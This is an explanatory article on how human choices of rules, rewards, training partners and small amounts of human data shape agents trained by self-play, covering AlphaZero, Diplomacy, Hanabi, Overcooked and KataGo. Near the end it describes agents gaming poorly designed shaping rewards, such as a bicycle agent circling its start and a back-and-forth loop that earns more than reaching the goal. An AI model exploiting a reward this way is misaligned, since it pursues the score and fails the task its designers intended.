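# How human values reach agents trained purely by self-play

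## What do humans still decide when an agent learns without human data?

In self-play, an artificial agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself as opponents or partners. Researchers have used it for board games, poker, video games and simulated robots, and in several of these the programs beat the best human players. Some of the programs began with random behaviour and never saw a record of a person playing. The best known of these, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The AI company DeepMind presented it in 2017.

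Even when an agent learns without copying anyone, people make decisions that shape what it learns. People invented chess and decided that checkmate wins the game, and people at DeepMind represented winning as a number and chose when to stop training AlphaZero. The question is how much of what people value can pass into an agent through decisions like these. AlphaZero is a good place to start because its designers published an itemised list of what they put in.

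### How AlphaZero learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more of a numerical reward becomes more likely. Training changes the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The reward function is a separate formula that turns what happens in training into the number the agent is trained to increase. Somebody has to write this function, even though the agent can learn without being shown good actions.

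*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero's training as a loop. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move (**p**) and a single number estimating how the game will end (*v*). Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are noise at first.

The program chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 800 simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. In these simulations, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with a high estimated value. The number of visits to each move gives a new and usually better set of move probabilities, **π**. The program draws its move from **π**, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. It then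 applies the rules to the final position and records an outcome *z* of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, or +1 for a win.

Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term measures the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large, and *c* sets its strength. The adjusted network then plays the next games. Because search improves on the network's first guess and the network learns to match the search, each round starts from a better guess than the one before.

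Within nine hours and 44 million games of chess, the loop produced a player stronger than Stockfish, the reigning champion program. In a fuller evaluation, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that the program won 155 and lost six of 1,000 games against Stockfish. The search probabilities come from the program's own calculations, so it learns which results are better than others only from the three numbers used to score finished games.

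### What DeepMind put in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of each game except its rules. The Methods section of the 2017 paper describes what that knowledge of the rules included.

| What DeepMind supplied | What the program uses it for | Does it define success? |
|---|---|---|
| A network matched to the grid of the board | Reading positions and proposing moves | No |
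| Perfect knowledge of the rules | Simulating moves during search, recognising the end of a game, scoring the result | Yes |
| Rules built into the encoding of positions and moves, such as castling, repetition, promotion and shogi's piece drops | Representing the full state of the game and the possible moves | No |
| The typical number of legal moves in each game | Scaling the random noise that makes the search explore | No |
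| A cap on the length of games | Ending very long games and assigning them a result | Yes |

Humans still decide how to score each outcome, including a draw. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that preceded AlphaZero, estimated the probability of winning and didn't need a value for draws. For chess, DeepMind scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. If it had scored a draw as −0.5, the same algorithm would have favoured riskier play in level positions. AlphaZero gets no reward for winning quickly or elegantly, because the score depends only on the result.

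The cap on length is mostly a practical measure, but a chess policy that would have won after the cap receives 0, so the designers in effect decided that a sufficiently slow win is a draw. In Go, human players usually finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead. A program playing itself can't do this, so DeepMind replaced the agreement with Tromp-Taylor rules, which are precise enough to score any position mechanically.

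The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the phrase "blank slate" badly misleading. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treated cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three. AlphaZero's programmers built in tree search and convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero had also relied on Go positions staying equivalent when rotated or reflected. DeepMind removed this feature for AlphaZero because chess lacks that symmetry, a decision that required some knowledge of chess. By Marcus's count, DeepMind's older system for Atari video games, which learned from screen pixels and the score, came closer to a blank slate.

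Marcus concluded that part of AlphaZero's strength came from its built-in structure. His argument assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered, which is plausible, though he had no test to cite. But this sort of structure mainly affects competence. If the sign of the game outcome *z* were reversed, the same search and network would learn to lose. Architecture can have some influence on what an agent does, since, as Marcus points out, every learning algorithm generalises in its own way. Two networks that behave alike in training may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Still, human values reach the agent far more through the scoring than through the architecture.

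### Objectives, norms and conventions

"Human values" include objectives, norms and conventions, which self-play handles very differently. Objectives are the outcomes people want, such as checkmate or a patient's recovery. Norms are people's expectations about how to treat others, such as not cheating and keeping promises. Conventions are arbitrary choices that let people coordinate, such as driving on the left. An objective can go straight into a reward function if someone can write a formula for it. Norms and conventions are harder to pass on because they depend on what other agents do, as game theory shows.

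The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard condition. Writing σ\* for the equilibrium strategies and *u* for payoffs, it requires for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σᵢ that

*u*ᵢ(σ\*ᵢ, σ\*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σ\*₋ᵢ)

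where −*i* means everyone else. When training against copies settles down, it tends to settle at such a point. (It may not settle: in rock-paper-scissors every fixed strategy loses to another one, and a simple learner can go round in circles.)

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and conventions help people settle on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner and have two restaurants to choose from. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same place and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and the payoffs favour neither. Two copies of an agent that train on this game can learn to meet every time, but which restaurant they use depends on their random initialisation. If a human partner has always gone to the other one, the agent and the human will fail to meet.

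It is debatable whether the copies then have a convention in the strict sense. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 analysis is the usual starting point, required the members of a population to expect one another to conform, and required all of this to be common knowledge among them. A neural network may have no such expectations. Tyler Burge objected that Lewis required too much. People who believe that theirs is the only possible language still speak by convention, because a different history would have given them a different language that served as well. Burge's version fits a self-play agent well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) loosens the social requirement too, arguing that a single person can form conventions that coordinate past and future selves. An agent whose partners are all copies of itself is very nearly that case. So self-play can produce conventions, but it cannot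 discover which ones people already use unless somebody builds that information into the training.

Norms raise a different difficulty. Following a convention suits an individual's own interest once others follow it, but following a social norm is "almost never in the immediate interest of the individual", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who both lie to the police serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so a learner that minimises its own sentence and treats its copy's choice as given ends up confessing. Both copies then serve seven years instead of two.

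If the same two players face each other indefinitely, cooperating for as long as the other cooperates can be an equilibrium, so behaviour that looks like a norm may appear without anyone writing it into the reward. This kind of cooperation cannot arise in chess, because the two players' scores always sum to zero and whatever helps one copy of the agent harms the other equally.

An agent that learns to cooperate may still not have cooperation as a goal of its own. An agent behaves in accord with a value when its conduct matches what the value recommends. To have the value as its own goal, it needs a disposition, a stable tendency that carries over to new situations, including ones where the conduct earns no reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people can likewise have good reason to be fair in a given situation without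 any general disposition to be fair, because their preference for being fair depends on what others will do and expect. In the entry's hypothetical example, a large band of thieves moves into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty from one another and soon have no reason to be honest themselves.

AlphaZero's perfect record of legal play is an extreme case of behavior that matches a rule the agent has no goal of following. The chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero before choosing. AlphaZero has no disposition against cheating, because it never has the option. Someone who watched only the games could not tell whether it was avoiding illegal moves or was unable to make them.

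Likeness to human behaviour is also weak evidence of human influence because the same rules and aim can lead people and a program to the same moves. Silver and colleagues found that, during training, AlphaZero discovered and frequently played all twelve of the most popular chess openings in an online database of human games, though it had seen none of those games. Its play differs from people's where human opinion about good play goes beyond what the rules reward. The 2018 account by Silver and colleagues notes that AlphaZero seems to give up its pieces more readily than human players do, and quotes the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu on its habit of moving the king to the centre of the board, against established theory.

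### From written rules to a chosen policy

Board games are a special case of a more general problem. Zhang and colleagues define a multi-agent learning problem by eight elements: the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, what each agent can observe, how actions change the state, the reward functions, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the distribution of starting states. Training adjusts each agent's policy to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ*r*ₜ over all time steps *t*, where *r*ₜ is the reward at that step. People normally specify all eight elements before learning begins. Their choice of γ determines how much less a reward counts the later it comes.

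For the purpose of following values through training, a coarser picture is more useful:

rules + reward + environment + curriculum → learning algorithm → policies → selection by people

The environment is the simulated world, including its physics, its resources and the other agents in it. The curriculum is the choice and order of tasks and opponents. In chess the rules are nearly the whole environment and the only opponent is the current network, so the parts are hard to see separately. They are easier to distinguish in OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, which describes simulated humanoid robots that learned a form of sumo wrestling, among other contests. The rule was that a wrestler lost if it left the ring, and the final reward was only for winning. Early on, OpenAI also rewarded behaviour such as standing up and staying near the centre, but gradually faded this shaping reward to zero.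 (OpenAI Five, the company's later system for the video game Dota 2, had a table of hand-set rewards.) The environment included bodies that could fall over. Wrestlers that met a single opponent learned tricks that worked on nobody else, so for the curriculum OpenAI drew opponents from several policies training in parallel and from earlier versions.

The wrestlers learned to tackle, duck and feint, though nobody had specified these moves. One of them also stayed upright in a simulated wind it had never encountered, while agents trained to walk by ordinary reinforcement learning fell over immediately. Its good balance is a disposition in the sense above, since it carried over to a situation with no opponent. Where that balance came from is less clear. The shaping reward had encouraged standing, but OpenAI had adapted it from a reward for teaching humanoids to walk, and the agents trained to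 walk fell. Being shoved by opponents probably contributed more to the wrestler's balance, though one demonstration is not enough to establish this.

Humans decide how to select a network after training, and sometimes during it. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network generated training games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best version. AlphaZero dropped this check and updated one network continually. DeepMind still decided to train for 700,000 steps and to judge the result by matches against champion programs. Such matches measure strength, so they give no advantage to a policy that is equally strong but more pleasant to play against.

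Observations and available actions are minor channels alongside architecture, and they shape the agent mainly through what designers leave out. AlphaZero's chess network receives the last eight positions and a few facts about the game, such as castling rights and repetitions. It receives nothing about the opponent as a person, so it cannot learn to respond to a beginner's frustration. Limiting the available actions can guarantee good conduct, as masking illegal moves does, but only against behavior the designers thought to exclude.

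### Which systems learned from scratch

A system trained by self-play may still have learned from human data. Zhang and colleagues note that the policies that enter self-play may be random or already trained on something else. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020), learned from the moves of human experts as well as from self-play, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, also began by imitating human games. If either program shows a human habit, the habit may come from those games, so it isn't evidence of what rules and rewards can pass on. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the sumo wrestlers provide clearer evidence because they did not learn from records of human play. A language model that improves by playing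 against itself is further from these cases than AlphaGo was, because it has already learned to predict an enormous quantity of human writing before self-play begins.

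## What do the rules of a game settle, and what do they leave open?

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess and scores for a win, a draw and a loss. They never told it what a bishop is worth or when to sacrifice a pawn. Researchers can test how far the rules fix such preferences by changing a rule and training the program again. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this for nine variants of chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*.

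### The same program under different rules

Each variant makes one main change to the rules. DeepMind trained a new network for each variant from random parameters, with the same settings and for one million steps, so any difference in play comes from the rules or from chance in training.

AlphaZero contains no list of piece values, so the team had to estimate them from its games. They took 10,000 games per variant, played at about one second per move, and fitted a very simple predictor of the result:

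*g*(*s*) = tanh(**w** · **d**)

Here **d** contains a constant and the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens in position *s*. The weights **w** minimize the average of (*z* − *g*)², where *z* is again the result of the game. Dividing a piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives that piece's value in pawns.

| Variant | Rule change | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
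|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also advance two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
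| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move one square sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The queen moves the same way in all six games. Its value falls from 9.5 pawns in classical chess to 5.92 in Pawn-sideways because pawns are more useful there. In both games, and in Torpedo, a queen is worth a little over three knights. In Pawn-sideways, the program therefore often gives up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a poor trade in classical chess.

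Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a gold standard. The sample doesn't cover the diversity of human play, AlphaZero's games run longer than people's, and a piece's value depends on the position and the stage of the game. They also didn't tune each network separately, so some may be stronger than others. The method does give values for classical chess close to the textbook 3, 3, 5 and 9. However, the weights describe which pieces are associated with winning, and nobody checked whether the network contains anything resembling them.

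When two moves lead to the same result under the rules, AlphaZero does not favor either. In Stalemate=win, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. In Self-capture, it occasionally took its own queen when it was already winning, which did not change the result.

### Why strong chess needs no knowledge of people

AlphaZero could ignore human habits and still beat everyone because chess has two players with exactly opposed interests. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, which may involve chance. The second player's payoff is −*u*(*x*, *y*). John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind

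max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. The middle is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The two are equal by the minimax theorem, and *v* is the value of the game.

Such a game may have several equilibria, but it doesn't matter which one each player has learned. Suppose (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria. No player gains by changing alone, so

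*u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*′) ≤ *u*(*x*′, *y*′) ≤ *u*(*x*′, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*)

The first and third steps hold because the second player, who wants *u* to be low, cannot lower it by leaving an equilibrium. The other two hold because the first player cannot raise it. The chain ends where it began, so all its terms are equal. Equilibria in these games are therefore interchangeable, and a player who learned *x* does as well against *y*′ as against *y*. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) conclude in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges fully in a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy.

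In a competitive game, an opponent who leaves the equilibrium can't hurt the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game tree. An agent that expects perfect opposition takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the paper's second tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent heads for the branch where good teamwork would earn 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result available.

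Interchangeability fails in the second kind of game. In the restaurant example, two people who follow different equilibria eat alone. Adding players can also make it fail, even when the payoffs still sum to a constant, because two players can now gain by cooperating against a third and have to agree on how.

### DORA with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, but only if the support order matches the attacking order exactly. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so any alliance has to form through the moves. In a draw, players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centres each controls. Seven equal players would average one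 seventh each, or 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without human games or shaping rewards. Its training resembles AlphaZero's, with one network to propose actions and another to estimate how well each player is doing. Because all players move at once, the search looks for an approximate equilibrium of the current turn instead of following single lines of play.

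DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which keeps the original map and rules. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. Over 26 games DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria. Its strategy was still well short of an equilibrium, since a program trained only to beat it won about 90% of the time. Von Neumann's guarantee applies to exact minimax strategies, so it didn't cover DORA's approximation, though that was good enough against human opponents.

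With seven players, an agent's score depended on which agents it played with. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. A difference in strength alone doesn't explain these results, because the stronger agent should have scored above an equal share, about 14.3%, when it was alone. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that the two agents had settled into different equilibria. For instance, two powers attacking a third need to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement is stable once everyone uses it, and a newcomer who uses the other one gets no support.

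The mismatch can arise without human data. Two DORAs that differed only in their random seeds scored 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone among six copies of the other. This is a single pair of training runs, but both scores are far below parity. The team also trained a related agent that started from networks fitted to human games. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots and 3.2% among six DORAs, so the starting point appears to have determined which players it did well among.

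With more than two players, self-play loses the guarantee but can still succeed. It has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, a game that gives players few chances to help one another.

### Counting conventions

A small calculation shows how quickly the odds of fitting in can fall. Suppose people follow *k* conventions, each a choice between two options, and an agent has learned the same activity with no human data. The probability that it matches them on all *k* is

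(1/2)ᵏ = 1/2ᵏ

For ten conventions this is 1 in 1,024, and for twenty it is about one in a million.

The calculation assumes that both options of every convention earn the same reward, that nothing in training biases the agent towards the option people use, and that the choices are independent. It also assumes that people agree among themselves and that the agent can't adjust once it meets them.

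Real cases depart from all of these assumptions. If something about the task gave the agent a 90% chance of choosing the human option for each convention, it would match all ten about 35% of the time. Some conventions go together, such as driving on the left and overtaking on the right, and these count as one. People may be flexible about which conventions they follow. The task may also not require full agreement. An agent that chooses each convention by coin toss will match half of them on average, which could be enough for working in a kitchen but could cause fatal accidents on a road.

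But the example does show why more training doesn't help. The options earn the same reward, so further practice gives the agent no reason to change its choice. A little information about people would be enough, because the *k* choices amount to *k* bits, and one clear observation of each convention would settle them all.

Two agents trained separately under these assumptions also match each other with probability 1/2ᵏ. Researchers can therefore easily look for arbitrary conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. This test is called cross-play, and the two DORAs failed it.

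### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested how well agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup on a dish, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play. The second came from a population of agents that trained together, with altered copies of the best replacing the worst. The third trained alongside a model of a human cook. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and fitted this model to some of them. They used the rest to build a separate simulated human for testing.

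Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent that had trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents without human data usually expected traffic to go one way round. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the human to deliver its soup while the human filled the bottom pot.

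These failures differ from those in the counting example because the human cooks had no fixed rule for the agent to match. The agent needed to be flexible, but it had never had a partner that required it. The disadvantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them. When this happens, the human picks up the convention from the agent.

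The human model was erratic as well as human-like, so any unpredictable partner might have helped as much. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training in a population should also make an agent more robust, yet it hadn't helped. But they suggested an experiment in which one agent trains on arbitrary kitchens, where it might have to learn the general habits that people use.

### Preparing for strangers without human data

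Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine, since 1 is more than 0.9, but two agents trained separately will choose the same one only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out, and they score 0.9 every time if they both pull it.

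Other-Play finds that lever by changing the training partner. Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²), the expected reward of two policies that learn together. Other-Play maximises

E over φ of *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. An agent that relies on an arbitrary label now fails in training, so it learns to use only what the structure of the game makes distinctive.

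The harder test was Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour and number. Because hints are scarce, good players use conventions that give each hint extra meaning. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play, which trained agents against random permutations of the colours, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, they scored 22.07 in cross-play with Other-Play and 17.65 without it.

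Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and worse on three. The sample is small and the players weren't experts. Yet the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only by random seed, so several training runs can produce a shared code that people don't know.

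Other-Play needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy for the colours in Hanabi but hard in general. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got competitive scores without such a list by training agents in levels, each responding to the one below it. Hu's team had earlier tried and abandoned this idea, but it worked when all the levels were trained at the same time. Neither method can use the labels themselves to coordinate. People do this constantly, as when friends who lose each other in New York guess that they should meet at a famous landmark, but an agent trained from scratch has no knowledge of landmarks.

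Another approach is to vary the partners an agent trains with. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with a population of self-play agents taken from different stages of their learning, so that it practices with clumsy cooks as well as skilled ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method meant to generate partners with different conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher with the resulting agent than the average score with an expert human partner, though only by a narrow statistical margin.

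A varied set of training partners can still lack preferences that humans have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. Its training partners had all been trained to maximise the same reward, so none of them favoured tomatoes more than the reward did. The paper proposes including partners with human-like preferences, even preferences that lower the score. This helps only if the designers have some idea of what people might prefer, so the choice of partners still depends on human knowledge.

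In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues at the University of Washington and Harvard in effect ran the experiment that Carroll's team had proposed. They used plain self-play with a single partner but generated the kitchens automatically, from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. They left the five standard kitchens out of training, then had 80 people play with the agents in two of them. With people, the new agent earned more than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in those kitchens. It earned less than E3T, another method that uses no human data, which adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict its actions. People still rated the new agent higher than E3T as a partner. They found it the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it bumped into them least.

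This is the best evidence here that an agent can learn cooperative habits from scratch that suit real people. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to avoid collisions as a general norm. Keeping out of a partner's way helps in almost any kitchen, so an agent can learn it by practicing in many kitchens. It is not obvious how the same approach could teach a convention that is arbitrary everywhere. An agent that played a billion versions of Hanabi would not learn which of two equally good hint codes a particular club uses.

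An agent can also learn about its partner during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports an *Overcooked* study with 119 participants, in which an agent that models its partner's strategy earned higher team scores than two strong alternatives. An agent that adapts this way needs a partner who will tolerate some early mistakes.

### Adding a little human play

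If the missing information is only a matter of which equilibrium people use, a few observations should go a long way. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in a traffic game with ten agents, each of which could see only its surroundings. Some training runs ended with everyone driving on one side of the road and some on the other. To steer the outcome, they added a term to the usual objective that rewards agreement with a small sample of observed behaviour:

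reward objective + λ · Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum runs over observed pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that someone took in it, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sample was too small to teach driving by imitation alone, but with it, self-play usually settled on the right side of the road. The argument assumes that the existing drivers are already in some equilibrium, so the data only has to identify which one. A later driving study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), found that combining 30 minutes of recorded driving with about 60 years of simulated experience markedly improved coordination with simulated human drivers.

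For Diplomacy, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used far more human data and kept it in force throughout training. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human players. Each player *i* in self-play then maximised

*u*ᵢ(π) − λ · *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the player's policy has moved from the human one. A large λ gives nearly human play and a small λ gives play that mostly pursues the reward. Their agent, Diplodocus, trained in a population with various values of λ and itself played with a low one. It therefore expected fairly human behaviour from others while playing hard itself.

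Sixty-two people took part in a 200-game tournament, with six humans and one unidentified agent in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each, while DORA averaged 13%, with a standard error of 3 points. The errors are too large to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it clearly outscored DORA. DORA had beaten experts in the two-player game. In this tournament its score was close to an equal share among seven players, but by rating it came only 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, a group that included beginners.

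An agent that started from the imitation policy and then trained by unrestricted self-play became steadily worse at predicting human moves. Diplodocus, which was penalized throughout training for departing from the imitation policy, got stronger while keeping most of its resemblance to human players.

### Giving an agent the conventions in words

Research on Hanabi has since moved to using partners that stand in for experienced players. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained these partners on more than 147,000 games from a website whose players share a written set of strategies, the H-group conventions. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

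The newest results come from language models, which do not learn from scratch. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to write a program that plays Hanabi. Each model had two hours to improve its program and could test it only in self-play. Some models also received a description of the basic H-group conventions. The finished programs played with the human stand-ins and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows those conventions. A hybrid method used one of the programs to guide the self-play of a neural network.

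| Method | With itself | With other runs of the same method | With human stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
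| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first three methods use no human data. Added randomness made separate runs almost perfectly compatible with one another, but they did worse than plain self-play agents when paired with the human stand-ins, so whatever bias made the runs agree did not move them towards human play. Off-belief learning, which limits the hidden meaning an agent can read into its partner's past actions, came within a few points of the best score with the stand-ins, but its score collapsed with Will-Hanabi, which sticks to its own conventions. An agent trained from scratch can apparently do well with stand-ins for experienced players by playing plainly, but it can't reconstruct their conventions.

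A written description closed most of that gap. Even without one, Claude Fable 5.1's programs did almost three times as well with Will-Hanabi as off-belief learning did. Pretraining may explain part of this, because the four main models tested scored between 83% and 89% when asked to recall the H-group conventions. But memory probably doesn't explain all of it. On a newer version of *Overcooked*, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, and its programs still worked better with separately produced partners than any from-scratch method tested did. Chirra and colleagues did not measure how much pretraining contributed, and all the partners in their experiments were programs.

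## How much of what designers want survives in the reward function?

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports the explanation from DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, that the program maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but it played this way because its reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty.

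A reward for winning leaves out everything else that people want from a game. Someone who studies with a Go program wants to see the best move even when the position is already won, and a program that ignores the margin of victory may not play it. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) describe a program for the small 9×9 board that can also aim for a higher score. They made victory its primary goal in games against people and noticed that it played some suboptimal moves as a result.

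KataGo, a Go program that starts from random play and uses no human games, has the missing preference in its objective. Suppose a game ends with a lead of *x* points, negative for a loss. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines its utility as

*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. In the second, *b* is the width of the board, *x*₀ is the network's predicted score at the start of the search, and *c* sets how much the score matters. Wu set *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent curve flattens away from *x*₀, so the program gains little by playing for a huge but unlikely score.

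With the new preference, KataGo trades some chance of winning for a higher score. With *c* = 0.4 on a full 19×19 board, scoring two points more than expected adds about 0.027 to the utility. A win and a loss differ by 2 in utility, so the program will give up roughly 1.3 percentage points of winning probability for those two points. It will still choose a certain win over a certain loss, because the score term cannot add or subtract more than 0.4. Wu accepted this tradeoff to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

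KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. These predictions help the network identify which part of the board led to a loss. Without them, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength in a two-day test. Using these quantities as prediction targets adds nothing to the utility, so people can tell a program which quantities matter without rewarding it for them.

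### Extra reward that leaves the goal unchanged

A reward that arrives once a game is also hard to learn from, because the agent must work out which of its many actions earned it. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, known as shaping rewards. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They did not penalise riding away from it, so the agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

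Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal after the last. Each step between positions, forward or back, gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. Going straight there gives −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward between positions, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back again then gains 1 each time, so an agent that never reaches the goal can collect more reward than any agent that does.

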